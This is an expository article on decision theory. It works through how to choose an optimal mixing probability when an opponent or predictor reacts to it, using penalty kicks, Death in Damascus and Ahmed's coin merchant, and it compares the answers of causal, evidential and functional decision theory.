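# Choosing a mixing probability when the other side's probabilities depend on it

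## How the best probability is found when the odds react to it

In decision theory and game theory, an agent following a mixed strategy chooses only the probability of each act and lets chance pick the act. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between two restaurants gives each a probability of one half. A pure act, such as simply going to one of the restaurants, is the special case in which one act has probability one. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines an agent with a drawer full of coins of every known bias, who chooses a mixed strategy by choosing a coin.

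Decision theorists usually assume that the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on the agent's mixing probability. This is true of the weather but often false of other people. A goalkeeper who has studied a striker's record will dive more often to the side the striker favours, so the odds the striker faces depend on the striker's own probabilities. The same happens when someone predicts the agent's decision or reasons as the agent does. In such cases randomizing can be strictly better than either pure act, and the best mixing probability generally differs from the one calculated with fixed odds.

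*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives an example from traffic. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers do not know which it has chosen. The careful style presumably does better, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows that they rarely take risks, other drivers cut them off, and careful driving loses part of its advantage. The trial compared the two styles while other drivers' behaviour was fixed, but wide use of the careful style changes that behaviour.

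### With fixed odds, a pure act is always among the best

Suppose an agent has two possible acts and the world has two possible states, where a state may be an opponent's move. The agent performs the first act with probability p, called the mixing probability, and the first state has probability q. The usual measure of an option's worth is its expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let U(p, q) be the agent's expected utility given p and q.

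The running example is a penalty kick with invented numbers. "Left" means the same side of the goal for both players, and each entry is the kicker's chance of scoring.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Here p is the probability that the kicker shoots left and q the probability that the keeper dives left, so

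U(p, q) = 0.50pq + 0.95p(1−q) + 0.75(1−p)q + 0.50(1−p)(1−q).

The products pq, p(1−q) and so on are correct only if the kicker's draw and the keeper's draw are independent. Zollman requires the same of any randomising device. No ordinary decision problem offers a magical coin that comes up "left" exactly when the keeper is about to dive right.

If the keeper dives left half the time whatever the kicker does, a shot to the left scores with probability 0.725 and a shot to the right with 0.625, so U = 0.625 + 0.1p. This is a straight line in p that is highest at p = 1. Any other fixed q also gives a straight line, whose slope is the difference between the values of the two pure acts. If the line rises, the first act for certain is best; if it falls, the second act for certain is best; and if it is flat, every p is equally good. An agent facing fixed odds therefore never needs to randomize. Zollman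 concludes that an agent with ordinary beliefs and values will mix only when it is indifferent between the acts in the mixture. Gibbard adds, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, that if a mixed strategy is rational by this calculation, then so is each move it might select, and so is any other lottery among those moves.

### With odds that react, the value can curve

Now let q depend on p. The response function f(p) is the probability q of the first state when the agent mixes with probability p. Substituting it for q leaves a function of the agent's own probability alone:

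V(p) = U(p, f(p)).

Suppose the keeper dives left exactly as often as the kicker shoots left, so that f(p) = p. Then V(p) = 0.5 + 0.7p(1−p), a parabola that rises from 0.5 at p = 0 to 0.675 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0.5 at p = 1. The two pure acts are now the kicker's two worst options.

This is consistent with expected utility theory, in which a mixture of two options is never worth more than the better of them, because choosing p = 1/2 does not mix the options p = 0 and p = 1 in that sense. Each p gives the kicker a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with their probabilities. At p = 1 the shot and the keeper both go left for certain, and at p = 0 both go right. A half-and-half mixture of those two lotteries is worth 0.5. At p = 1/2, however, the kicker and the keeper each go left half the time, independently, so all four outcomes have probability one quarter, and the two in which the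 keeper goes the wrong way raise the average to 0.675. Expected utility theory requires the value of a lottery to be linear in the lottery's own probabilities, which here are p², p(1−p), (1−p)p and (1−p)², and none of these is linear in p.

Zollman gives an everyday example of the same kind. A judgmental acquaintance offers a guest two cookies, one much larger than the other, and will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and falsely modest for taking the small one. If the guest tosses a coin in plain view, the acquaintance may think well of the guest either way, which neither pure act can achieve. Zollman cautions that the agent in such cases gains only from how randomizing affects someone else, not from being unsure about its own act. The same is true of the penalty. A kicker who could shoot left every time while the keeper still dived left only half the time would score with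 probability 0.725 and have no reason to randomize.

### The slope of V, and the search for its highest point

Differentiating V by the chain rule gives

V′(p) = ∂U/∂p + (∂U/∂q)·f′(p).

The term ∂U/∂p is the direct effect, which measures what the agent gains by putting a little more weight on the first act while the odds stay fixed. The product (∂U/∂q)·f′(p) is the reaction effect, which is how far the odds move times what each unit of movement is worth to the agent. The fixed-probability calculation, in which the agent picks the best p while treating q as fixed, leaves out the reaction effect.

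At p = 0.5 in the penalty example, the direct effect is +0.10, because shots to the left score with probability 0.725 and shots to the right with probability 0.625. The reaction effect is −0.10, because a keeper who dives left more often hurts the kicker's shots to the left more than he helps the shots to the right. The two effects cancel, and V is at its peak. A kicker who looks only at the direct effect expects to gain 0.10 per unit of probability moved to the left, so he always shoots left. The keeper then always dives left, and the kicker scores half the time.

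Repeating the calculation does not help, because whenever the keeper always dives to one side, the other side is better. The result stays the same only at p = 9/14, about 0.643, where a keeper with q = 9/14 makes both sides equally good.

| p | Chance of scoring when the keeper matches p | Better side if the keeper then stays put |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | left (0.950 against 0.500) |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | left (0.725 against 0.625) |
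| 9/14 | 0.661 | neither (0.661 each) |
| 1 | 0.500 | right (0.750 against 0.500) |

A mixing probability with this property is ratifiable, meaning it is still best when q stays fixed at f(p). Skyrms (1990) recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions, in a theory meant for cases where the states are not independent of the acts. But a ratifiable p need not be a good one. At 9/14 the direct effect is zero while the reaction effect is −0.20, so the kicker would do better by shooting left less often.

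In the penalty example the difference is small, 0.675 against 0.661, but in other problems it can be arbitrarily large. Bell and colleagues construct a problem in which one act always pays 1 more than the other, but both payoffs are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the agent's probability of choosing the better-paying act. This reduction depends on p and not on which act the agent then performs. The best p is 101/200, with an expected payoff of about 0.50. The only ratifiable choice is to take the better-paying act for certain, which gives a payoff of −24.

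Machine learning researchers arrived at the same two concepts independently of the philosophers. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner whose policy, its rule for choosing acts, changes the rewards and dynamics of its environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy "performatively optimal" if it has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the environment it brings about, and "performatively stable" if no other policy would do better in the environment that the stable policy brings about. A performatively optimal policy corresponds to the p that maximises V, and a performatively stable one to a ratifiable p. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the stable policy as a suboptimal substitute, which earlier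 researchers pursued because the optimum was hard to reach.

With two acts, the optimum is easy to find. Substituting f into U gives V(p), and the first candidates are the solutions of V′(p) = 0. V has to be calculated at each one, since a flat point may be a minimum rather than a maximum. V(0) and V(1) also need checking, because V can be highest at an endpoint without being flat there. The other candidates are the values of p where V has a corner or f has a jump, which the derivative can't identify.

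Matching pennies, as Zollman describes it, has such a corner. Ann and Bob each lay down a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and otherwise Bob wins. Suppose Bob's belief about Ann's probability of heads is always correct and he makes his best reply to it. If Ann plays heads with probability 0.75, Bob always plays tails and Ann loses three times out of four. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, V(p) is 2p − 1 for p up to 1/2 and 1 − 2p above that. The slope jumps from 2 to −2 at p = 1/2 without passing through zero, so the peak is a corner at that point.

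A keeper as sharp as Bob would also change the answer to the penalty problem. He would dive left whenever p was above 5/14 and right whenever it was below, rather than matching the kicker's frequencies. This would move the kicker's best probability from 0.5 to 5/14 and lower its value from 0.675 to 0.661. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the best p by itself.

Where f jumps, the agent should compare the value of V at the jump with the values that V approaches from either side. If one of these limits is higher than every value V attains, there is no best p, because some other p is always better. This happens in one version of Newcomb's problem. It cannot happen if f is continuous, because V is then continuous too, and a continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1 always has a maximum. Bell and colleagues make the same observation for any number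 of acts, and they think that continuity holds in many realistic cases. For example, someone who cannot extract an agent's exact probabilities can still estimate them from samples of its behaviour, and the response then varies smoothly with p. A best p can also exist without continuity, as it does for Ann even though Bob's response jumps at one half.

### A formula for two acts and matching odds

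When f(p) = p, the whole problem comes down to four numbers. Let a be the payoff of the first act in the first state, b that of the first act in the second state, c that of the second act in the first state, and d that of the second act in the second state. The letters a and d thus belong to the cases in which the other side matches the agent, b and c to those in which it does not. Then

V(p) = ap² + (b+c)p(1−p) + d(1−p)² = (a+d−b−c)p² + (b+c−2d)p + d.

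Setting the derivative to zero gives

best p = (2d−b−c) / (2(a+d−b−c)).

For the ratifiable p, take the direct effect alone, which is (b−d) + q(a+d−b−c), put q = p and set the result to zero:

ratifiable p = (d−b) / (a+d−b−c).

Subtracting the ratifiable p from the best p leaves

gap = (b−c) / (2(a+d−b−c)).

In the penalty example, a+d−b−c is −0.7, and the formulas give a best p of 0.5, a ratifiable p of 9/14 and a gap of −1/7.

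The ratifiable p is the best p only when b = c, meaning the agent profits equally from the two kinds of mismatch. This is because the slope V′ at the ratifiable p is c − b. The kicker gains more from fooling the keeper with a shot to the left (0.95) than with a shot to the right (0.75), so V is falling at the ratifiable p and the best p is lower. An agent that uses the ratifiable p instead of the best p loses (b−c)²/(4|a+d−b−c|), which is about 0.014 for the kicker.

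V has a peak only if a+d−b−c is below 0. For the peak to fall strictly between 0 and 1, the average of b and c must also exceed both a and d, meaning that the agent does better on average when the other side mismatches than in either matched case. If a+d−b−c is above 0, V has a trough instead, and the agent should take whichever pure act has the higher matched payoff. The formula for the ratifiable p also holds only when its result lies between 0 and 1. Taking the first act for certain is ratifiable when a is at least c, and taking the second for certain is ratifiable when d is at least b.

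Bell and colleagues discuss a coordination game in which both formulas pick the worst policy, because the expected payoff dips between the pure acts. Two players get 2 each if both choose the first act, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. The opponent draws his act from the same mixed strategy as the agent. Both formulas give p = 1/3, which is ratifiable but has an expected payoff of 2/3, the lowest of any p. The pure acts, which bring 2 and 1, are also ratifiable. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Equilibrium reasoning alone therefore does not rule out 1/3.

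### What exactly the other side foresees

This assumes that the other side reacts to p and not to the outcome of the random draw. A distribution predictor knows the agent's probability but not how the draw will come out, while a draw predictor foresees the outcome too. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, calls these "type-2" and "type-1" respectively. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, call them mixed-strategy and pure-strategy simulation. Their example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Learning only the robot's mixed strategy doesn't help an opponent, but an opponent who learns its next move wins every time.

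Against a perfect draw predictor who always matches the agent, V(p) = ap + d(1−p). This is again a straight line, so some pure act is among the best. For the kicker, V(p) is 0.5 for every p. V(p) is still a straight line if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the error rate does not depend on p. In Zollman's poker example, bluffing at random helps against a strong player who can anticipate how an opponent thinks, but not against one who has spotted a "tell", a mannerism that gives the bluff away.

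Confusing the two predictors can produce large errors. In one of Plommer's problems, a game-show host foresees which of two boxes, A and B, the contestant will open and puts $100 in the other. Box A also contains an extra $10. Because the host foresees the act itself, the contestant never gets the $100, so opening A with probability p is worth V(p) = 10p, or $5.50 when p is 11/20. At that p, the contestant thinks the $100 has a 9/20 chance of being in A, and each box taken separately looks worth $55. The mistake is to give the mixed decision that value too. Plommer finds this mistake in the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's treatment of such cases and traces it to the independence assumption. He compares it to betting on the species of two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A bet on Tim being a cat is fair, and so is a bet on Tim being a dog, but a gambler who must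 bet "dog" if Tom is a cat and "cat" if Tom is a dog is certain to lose.

In an investment game from Kovařík and colleagues, the best p depends on what the predictor can see. Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for money. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each of them gains $20,000; if it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains as much; if she walks out, nobody gains anything. If Alice can examine the robot before deciding but sees only its probability p of cooperating, she trusts it when p is at least 5/6, with ties resolved in Bob's favor. Bob's best robot then has p = 5/6 and earns him about $33,300 on average. If she can see what the robot will actually do, Bob earns $20,000 times p on average, so his best robot always cooperates. When Alice sees only the probability and p is 5/6, she expects to gain nothing, so she cannot recover even a small cost of examining the robot. A response to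 p that depends on such effort lasts only while the effort is worthwhile, and Kovařík and colleagues conclude that this kind of simulation does not help either player in this game.

Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent once, with fresh random numbers. The copy performs the first act with probability p, independently of the agent's own draw, so the predictor counts as a distribution predictor here even though he samples only one act. This is one natural way to get f(p) = p.

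### Whether the agent may count the reaction

Nobody disputes using V when the choice of p causes q, as when a goalkeeper watches a season of penalties and adapts. The disagreement is about cases where the other side has already acted, such as when a predictor has made his forecast or a copy of the agent has run. In these cases, the agent's p is evidence about q but does not cause it.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the act cannot affect. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision aims ["for the good and not just signs of the good"]. Once the forecast exists, the agent cannot affect q, so only the direct effect counts. But the agent's opinion about q may shift as its plans become clear, so some causal decision theorists added the requirement that an option be ratifiable. Schwarz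 describes this requirement as a popular response, in the early 1980s, to apparent counterexamples. With it, a CDT kicker facing a keeper who perfectly forecasts p ends at 9/14, not 0.5. Bell and colleagues report that philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent judges an option by the expected utility conditional on choosing it. Conditional on choosing p, the probability of the first state is f(p), so the expected utility is V(p). *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this standard for the best policy "ex ante", as judged before the decision problem begins, and writes the dependence of the other parties on the agent's policy as an arbitrary function. It matters that the options are values of p, because an evidential agent who has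 already settled on p = 0.5 and then asks which way to shoot learns nothing more about a distribution predictor from the shot, and so prefers the left.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, assuming that the same function would yield the same output everywhere else it runs. If the output is a mixing probability, and the predictor has worked through the same function, then p and f(p) change together and the agent maximises V. The forum post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* finds the FDT answer to a related problem by setting the agent's probability equal to the predicted probability and then differentiating. Differentiating first, with the prediction fixed, leaves out the reaction effect.

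Causal decision theorists and defenders of V disagree about what the kicker should do after settling on p = 0.5. By then the keeper has made his forecast, q is 0.5, and a shot to the left scores with probability 0.725, against 0.625 for the right. A causal decision theorist therefore sees no reason to let the coin send the ball to the right. She can grant that it would have been wise to become, well before the match, a player who mixes evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this reply for Newcomb's problem, where it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it leads to is not rational. A defender of V answers that a kicker who predictably drops the coin at this point never had a mixing probability of 0.5. That kicker's p is 1, so the keeper has already forecast a shot to the left and dives that way.

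## Death in Damascus when Death matches your odds

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) contains one of the best-known examples of a choice that undermines itself. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death had been surprised because he knew that their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the tale through a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham back to the ninth century, and thinks it is probably older.

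To turn the tale into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper give Death an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the appointed time. The man knows all this. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book says Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer; if he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, so neither pure act is ratifiable. Armendt notes that William Harper later proposed an even mixture of the two, which is ratifiable, and that Paul Weirich ruled out this solution by stipulating that Death would hunt down anyone who randomised, wherever he was.

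In Soares and Levinstein's version, the traveller values survival at $1,000, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, and Death foresees perfectly where the traveller will be. In March 2017, Stuart Armstrong put a weaker Death into the same problem in a post on the forum LessWrong, *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*. His Statistical Death, which he calls a distribution predictor, goes to Aleppo with the same probability as the traveller, by an independent draw.

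### Two orders of differentiation

Let x be the probability that the traveller flees to Aleppo and y the probability that Death goes there. (These are the p and q of the penalty kick.) The traveller survives if the two are in different cities, so his expected utility in dollars is

U(x, y) = 1000(x(1−y) + (1−x)y) − x.

If y is fixed, differentiating with respect to x gives 999 − 2000y. The traveller should flee if y is below 999/2000 and stay if it is above, and the two cities are equally good if y equals 999/2000. Since Death matches the traveller's odds, y must equal x, so the ratifiable mixing probability is x = 999/2000, or 0.4995.

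Now set y = x before differentiating. The expected utility becomes

V(x) = 2000x(1−x) − x = 1999x − 2000x².

Its derivative is 1999 − 4000x, which is zero at x = 1999/4000, or 0.49975. The second derivative is −4000, so this is a maximum.

Both calculations use the same formula and the same fact about Death, but only the second maximises what the traveller gets. We can picture U as the height of a surface above a square, with x along one side and y along the other. Because Death matches the traveller's odds, only points on the diagonal y = x can occur, and V is the surface's height along that diagonal. Differentiating with y fixed means moving parallel to the x side, which compares a point on the diagonal with points off it that the traveller can never reach.

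The first calculation finds the y at which the traveller's choice makes no difference, not the x that maximises his expected payoff. The equation 999 − 2000y = 0 contains no x, and its solution is y = 999/2000. If Death goes to Aleppo with that probability, every x is worth $499.50. The traveller's own probability enters only afterwards, through the condition y = x, which makes his beliefs about Death agree with his plans. Every plan with y = x meets that condition, so the condition can't identify the best one.

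With a $1 fare, the best x is worth $499.500125 and the ratifiable x is worth $499.50, a negligible difference. If the trip were free, as in the original story, both calculations would give x = 1/2.

### A fare of $400

A higher fare makes the difference visible. If the trip costs $400, then

U(x, y) = 1000(x(1−y) + (1−x)y) − 400x.

With y fixed, the derivative of V with respect to x is 600 − 2000y, which is zero at y = 0.3, so the ratifiable x is 0.3. With y = x, V(x) is 2000x(1−x) − 400x, its derivative is 1600 − 4000x, and the best x is 0.4. Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the traveller's probability of survival from 0.42 to 0.48 and his average spending from $120 to $160, so V rises from 300 to 320.

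At x = 0.3, each city is worth 300, so the traveller has no reason to change x if he thinks Death's odds will stay where they are. But if he flees to Aleppo slightly more often, Death also goes there more often. This helps the traveller on balance, because he is still in Damascus about 70% of the time. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.31 raises V by about 3.8, all of it from Death's response.

When the traveller flees with probability 0.4, the fixed-probability calculation now favours staying. Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.4, so staying is worth $400. Fleeing saves the traveller with probability 0.6 and costs $400, so it is worth $200. Staying also looks better than mixing, which is worth $320. But a traveller who is certain to stay gets nothing, because Death is then certain to be in Damascus.

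The ratifiable probability has one practical advantage. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* raises the worry that an agent who mixes will reconsider and turn back once it notices itself fleeing. If Death draws independently, a traveller with x = 0.3 isn't tempted to turn back, because he learns nothing about where Death is when his coin sends him to Aleppo, and both cities are still worth 300 to him. A traveller with x = 0.4 whose coin sends him to Aleppo would rather go home, like the kicker tempted to ignore his coin, so the extra 20 is available only to someone who can be relied on to follow the coin.

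For any fare c up to $1,000, the ratifiable x is 1/2 − c/2000 and the best x is 1/2 − c/4000. The fare should move the traveller only half as far from even odds as the fixed-probability calculation implies. A small step towards even odds makes his own whereabouts harder to guess and also makes Death spread himself more evenly, but the fixed-probability calculation includes only the first benefit. Since V is a parabola that peaks halfway between the ratifiable x and one half, those two values of x are worth the same. With a $400 fare, a traveller who ignores the fare and tosses a fair coin gets 300, the same as one who uses the ratifiable probability.

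| Fare | Ratifiable x | Its value | Best x | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4995 | 499.500 | 0.49975 | 499.500125 |
| $400 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.4 | 320 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 125 |
| $1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 80 |

The last row is the hardest for a causal decision theorist to accept. At $1,200, the trip costs more than the traveller's life is worth to him. Fleeing leaves him $200 worse off than staying if Death is in Damascus and $2,200 worse off if Death is in Aleppo, so staying is better wherever Death is. Even so, a traveller who flees a fifth of the time averages $80, while one who never flees gets $0. Every trip is a loss, even when he escapes Death. He gains only in the 16% of cases where he stays and Death goes to Aleppo, and Death would never go there if the traveller never did.

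Soares and Levinstein describe a case with the same feature in which Death foresees the act itself. Their traveller can go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where dying brings a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Wherever Death is, the climb is worse than at least one of the cities, and on their account it is worse than both. But Death will be wherever the traveller goes, so the climb yields $500 and either city yields nothing. Their causal agent stays off the mountain and their FDT agent climbs it. The traveller has no need to randomise in that case. With matched odds, however, always fleeing at a fare of $1,200 is the worst plan, and the inferior act is worth performing only some of the time.

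### Armstrong's error and its correction

Armstrong wanted to know how a refined form of CDT would handle these two Deaths. The philosopher James Joyce holds that an agent should act only on assessments that use all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. When someone has predicted the agent's choice, its own inclinations are part of that evidence, so it revises its beliefs about itself and the predictor together until they stop changing. Armstrong calls this equilibrium CDT.

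Equilibrium CDT's answer is 999/2000. An equilibrium agent compares its acts while holding Death's odds fixed, and the equality of x and y is only a condition on where its beliefs settle. In his first post, Armstrong substituted y = x before differentiating and gave equilibrium CDT's answer as 1999/4000. He concluded that the theory fails against a Death who foresees the act but agrees with FDT against Statistical Death. He marked the post as an error, left it up as a historical record, and explained in a note that he should have differentiated first and then equated the two probabilities.

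The figure 1999/4000 is right for a traveller who wants the most he can get from Statistical Death, though the note is easy to misread as saying otherwise. Armstrong's mistake was to attribute it to equilibrium CDT. In the corrected post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, he gives both figures and describes what he now finds odd about the theory, which is that x and y must be equal, yet a small change in x does not cause a small change in y.

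### Moving the randomness outside the agent

The corrected post adds an argument that equilibrium CDT is unstable because a causally irrelevant change to the problem alters the theory's answer. The argument starts with the case where Death foresees everything and the fare is $1. An equilibrium agent flees with probability 999/2000 and calculates an expected payoff of $499.50. But Death always finds the agent, so it actually loses about 50 cents on average, from paying the fare.

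Armstrong then has the agent output a number X between 0 and 1 instead of deciding whether to flee. An outside process draws a number Z uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent flees if Z is less than X. An agent that outputs 0.3 flees 30% of the time, just as if it had tossed a biased coin in its head. Death foresees both X and Z, and goes to Aleppo exactly when Z is less than X.

Armstrong says that an agent considering an output x should expect Death to respond to that same x. Death then finds the agent every time, and the output is worth −x because the trip costs x on average. The best output is 0, so the agent should stay in Damascus, as FDT also recommends.

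The agent might still randomise over X itself, treating Death as drawing his own value of X independently from the same distribution. It would then output 0 with probability 1001/2000 and 1 with probability 999/2000, the same answer as before. Armstrong replies that this would be the right way to treat a weaker figure, "Average Death", who knows the distribution of X but not its value. An agent that reasons this way about both Deaths ignores a difference that Joyce's own principle requires it to take into account. Against the Death who foresees X, every distribution with average m is worth −m, and staying is best.

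The old answer is slightly wrong even for Average Death, where the best probability is 1999/4000. To reach it, Armstrong adds another layer, in which the agent outputs the distribution of X and evaluates each distribution on the assumption that Average Death has predicted it. He finds this nested recursion clumsy and concludes that equilibrium CDT is a partial version of FDT.

### What a causal theorist can answer

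The argument depends on the claim that an output of x is worth −x, which a causal theorist need not accept. Under CDT, the agent evaluates each possible output while holding Death's forecast fixed, just as it did when the options were staying and fleeing. Suppose the agent expects to output 0. Death is then in Damascus whatever Z turns out to be, and by outputting 1 the agent would reach Aleppo safely, for a value of 999. So X = 0 isn't ratifiable. No other single number is either, because an agent that expects to output some x above 0 would do better to output 0, since it would then survive whenever Z falls below x.

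The only ratifiable plan is to output 0 with probability 1001/2000 and 1 with probability 999/2000. If Death has foreseen a draw from that distribution and the agent doesn't know the result, the agent expects $499.50 from every output. Moving the randomness outside the agent has not changed the answer. At the next layer, too, an agent that holds the forecast fixed ends at 999/2000. The answer changes only when the agent stops holding the forecast fixed, which it could have done in the original problem without X or Z.

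Armstrong anticipates the objection that his calculation is no longer causal. He replies that the equilibrium approach has already given up strict causality by letting beliefs about Death depend on beliefs about the agent's own act. This reply confuses what an act is evidence of with what it causes, which CDT keeps separate. Someone who notices himself reaching for an umbrella may infer that he has seen clouds, without thinking that leaving the umbrella at home would clear the sky. Likewise, an equilibrium agent learns about Death from its own inclinations but does not think that a different output would change what Death does. The argument therefore fails to show that equilibrium CDT is unstable.

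Armstrong's complaint about the two Deaths is harder to dismiss. Arbital describes a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the agent survives. An equilibrium agent buys it because either city seems to offer about an even chance of survival. This is a good purchase against Average Death, because the agent does survive about half the time. The ticket never pays against the Death who foresees the draw, but the agent buys it even though it knows it faces that Death.

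It is also doubtful that equilibrium CDT requires the agent to mix at all. Soares and Levinstein point out that 0.4995 is primarily the agent's degree of belief that it will flee. On their account, Joyce permits either act at that point, or a coin of any bias, and the matching coin is their own assumption. Armendt recommends picking one of the tied options. This is harmless if Death's odds are fixed, but an agent that predictably picks Damascus has x = 0, and a Death who matches its odds will be there.

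Schwarz, a causal theorist, accepts part of Armstrong's point but not his conclusion. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he argues that if Death can foresee how an undecided agent will end up acting, then being undecided means certain death and should be valued accordingly. An undecided agent would see a 50% chance of survival in either city, and so would want to decide. But deciding on either city makes the other look better. Schwarz concludes that no decision and no state of indecision is stable, and says he is not sure what the agent should do. Dmitri Gallow replies in a comment that an equilibrium exists even if indecision counts as a third option, one in which the agent gives indecision probability 0 and each city probability 1/2. But that state seems no different from being undecided between the cities, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Gallow concludes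 that a causal theorist of this kind should not count indecision as an option.

The problem Schwarz describes does not arise if Death only matches the agent's odds. At x = 0.4995, the agent's actual prospects are worth $499.50, which is also what going to either city seems to be worth, so a causal theorist can regard the mixture as stable even when valuing it as Schwarz does. With the $400 fare, the corresponding mixture is x = 0.3, which is just as stable but still worth $20 less than the mixture at x = 0.4.

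## Paying for a coin that Death cannot predict

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant to the story. Death still foresees very reliably which city the traveller will choose. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin that sends the traveller to Aleppo on heads and keeps him in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee that the traveller will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

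Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the fee for tossing the coin is d. Wherever Death waits, the coin sends the traveller to the other city half the time, so the toss is worth 5 − d. A traveller who picks a city himself will almost certainly find Death there, so picking is worth about 0. EDT therefore recommends the toss at any fee below about 5.

CDT recommends refusing to pay for the coin. Suppose the traveller thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and holds that credence fixed. Each city is then worth 5 to him, and the toss gives him the same chance of survival for an extra d. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT recommends refusing at any other credence too. If the traveller's credence that Death is in Damascus is r, going to Aleppo is worth 10r and staying is worth 10(1 − r). These add up to 10, so the better of them is worth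 at least 5, which is more than the toss's 5 − d however small the fee. Ahmed thinks paying for the toss is the only rational choice, and concludes that CDT is false.

The merchant sells a coin that gives the traveller a mixing probability of one half, with an outcome that Death cannot foresee. Defenders of CDT have mostly replied that the traveller's own deliberation already gives him this for free.

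### Letting the credences settle

Brian Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce describe how an equilibrium agent's beliefs about itself and Death settle step by step. The agent raises the probability of the act that looks best, but only a little. It then revises its opinion about Death to match, recalculates, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) gives one of Skyrms's rules for the size of each step. The agent averages the expected utilities of its acts, weighted by their current probabilities. An act's excess is the amount by which its expected utility exceeds this average, or zero if it doesn't. To find each act's new probability, the agent multiplies the current one by k, a number that measures the agent's caution, adds the act's excess, and divides by k plus the sum of the excesses. Suppose the fee is 1, k is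 10, and the traveller starts with probabilities of 0.5 for staying, 0.3 for going and 0.2 for tossing. If he expects Death to predict a direct choice perfectly, and to be equally likely to be in either city if he tosses, his probabilities change as follows.

| Round | Stay | Go | Toss | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
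| 2 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 4.96 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The toss is worth 4 throughout. By the third round the two cities are level, and from then on the toss's remaining probability slowly shifts to them. Lu shows that the process can only come to rest with each city at one half and the toss at zero, because at a resting point every act with any probability must be tied for best, and the toss never ties with the better city.

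The three philosophers justify this process differently. According to Plommer, Joyce argues that an agent's beliefs should be consistent. An agent that believes it maximises expected utility shouldn't also think it might perform an act that falls short of the maximum, so it must revise its credences until the acts it might perform have equal expected utility. Arntzenius holds that decision theory prescribes only the credences an agent should have about its own acts, and doesn't say which acts are rational.

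None of this saves a traveller whose pick Death can foresee. He refuses the coin, breaks the tie some other way, and finds Death waiting. How well CDT does in Ahmed's problem therefore depends on how an evenly split traveller picks a destination, and on how much of that process Death can foresee.

### Mixed acts as options

Harper counts mixed acts among the traveller's options. He imagines an ideal reasoner who returns to an even split whenever he notices himself drifting from it. If such a person's reasoning controls his intentions, Harper says, he "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If forced to choose, he would go to either city with an objective chance of one half, without using a coin. Harper also assumes that Death can predict the odds of such a device but not its outcome, whether the device is inside the agent or outside. The traveller then gets 5 without paying,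 so CDT is right to recommend refusing the merchant's offer. Lu agrees and adds that the traveller could toss the penny he was going to pay.

Harper would let an agent choose only among ratifiable options, and he defends this rule with a game that Reed Richter had used against CDT. Two partners each choose between two acts. Each gets 10 if both choose the first act, loses 1,000 if both choose the second, and gets 100 if they choose differently. The agent expects its partner to make the same choice. Richter recommended the first act, which avoids the loss, and objected that this act is unstable under CDT. Harper replies that the agent should perform the first act with probability 0.9244. If the partner mixes with the same probability, the agent's expected payoff is 16.8, compared with 10 if both simply choose the first act.

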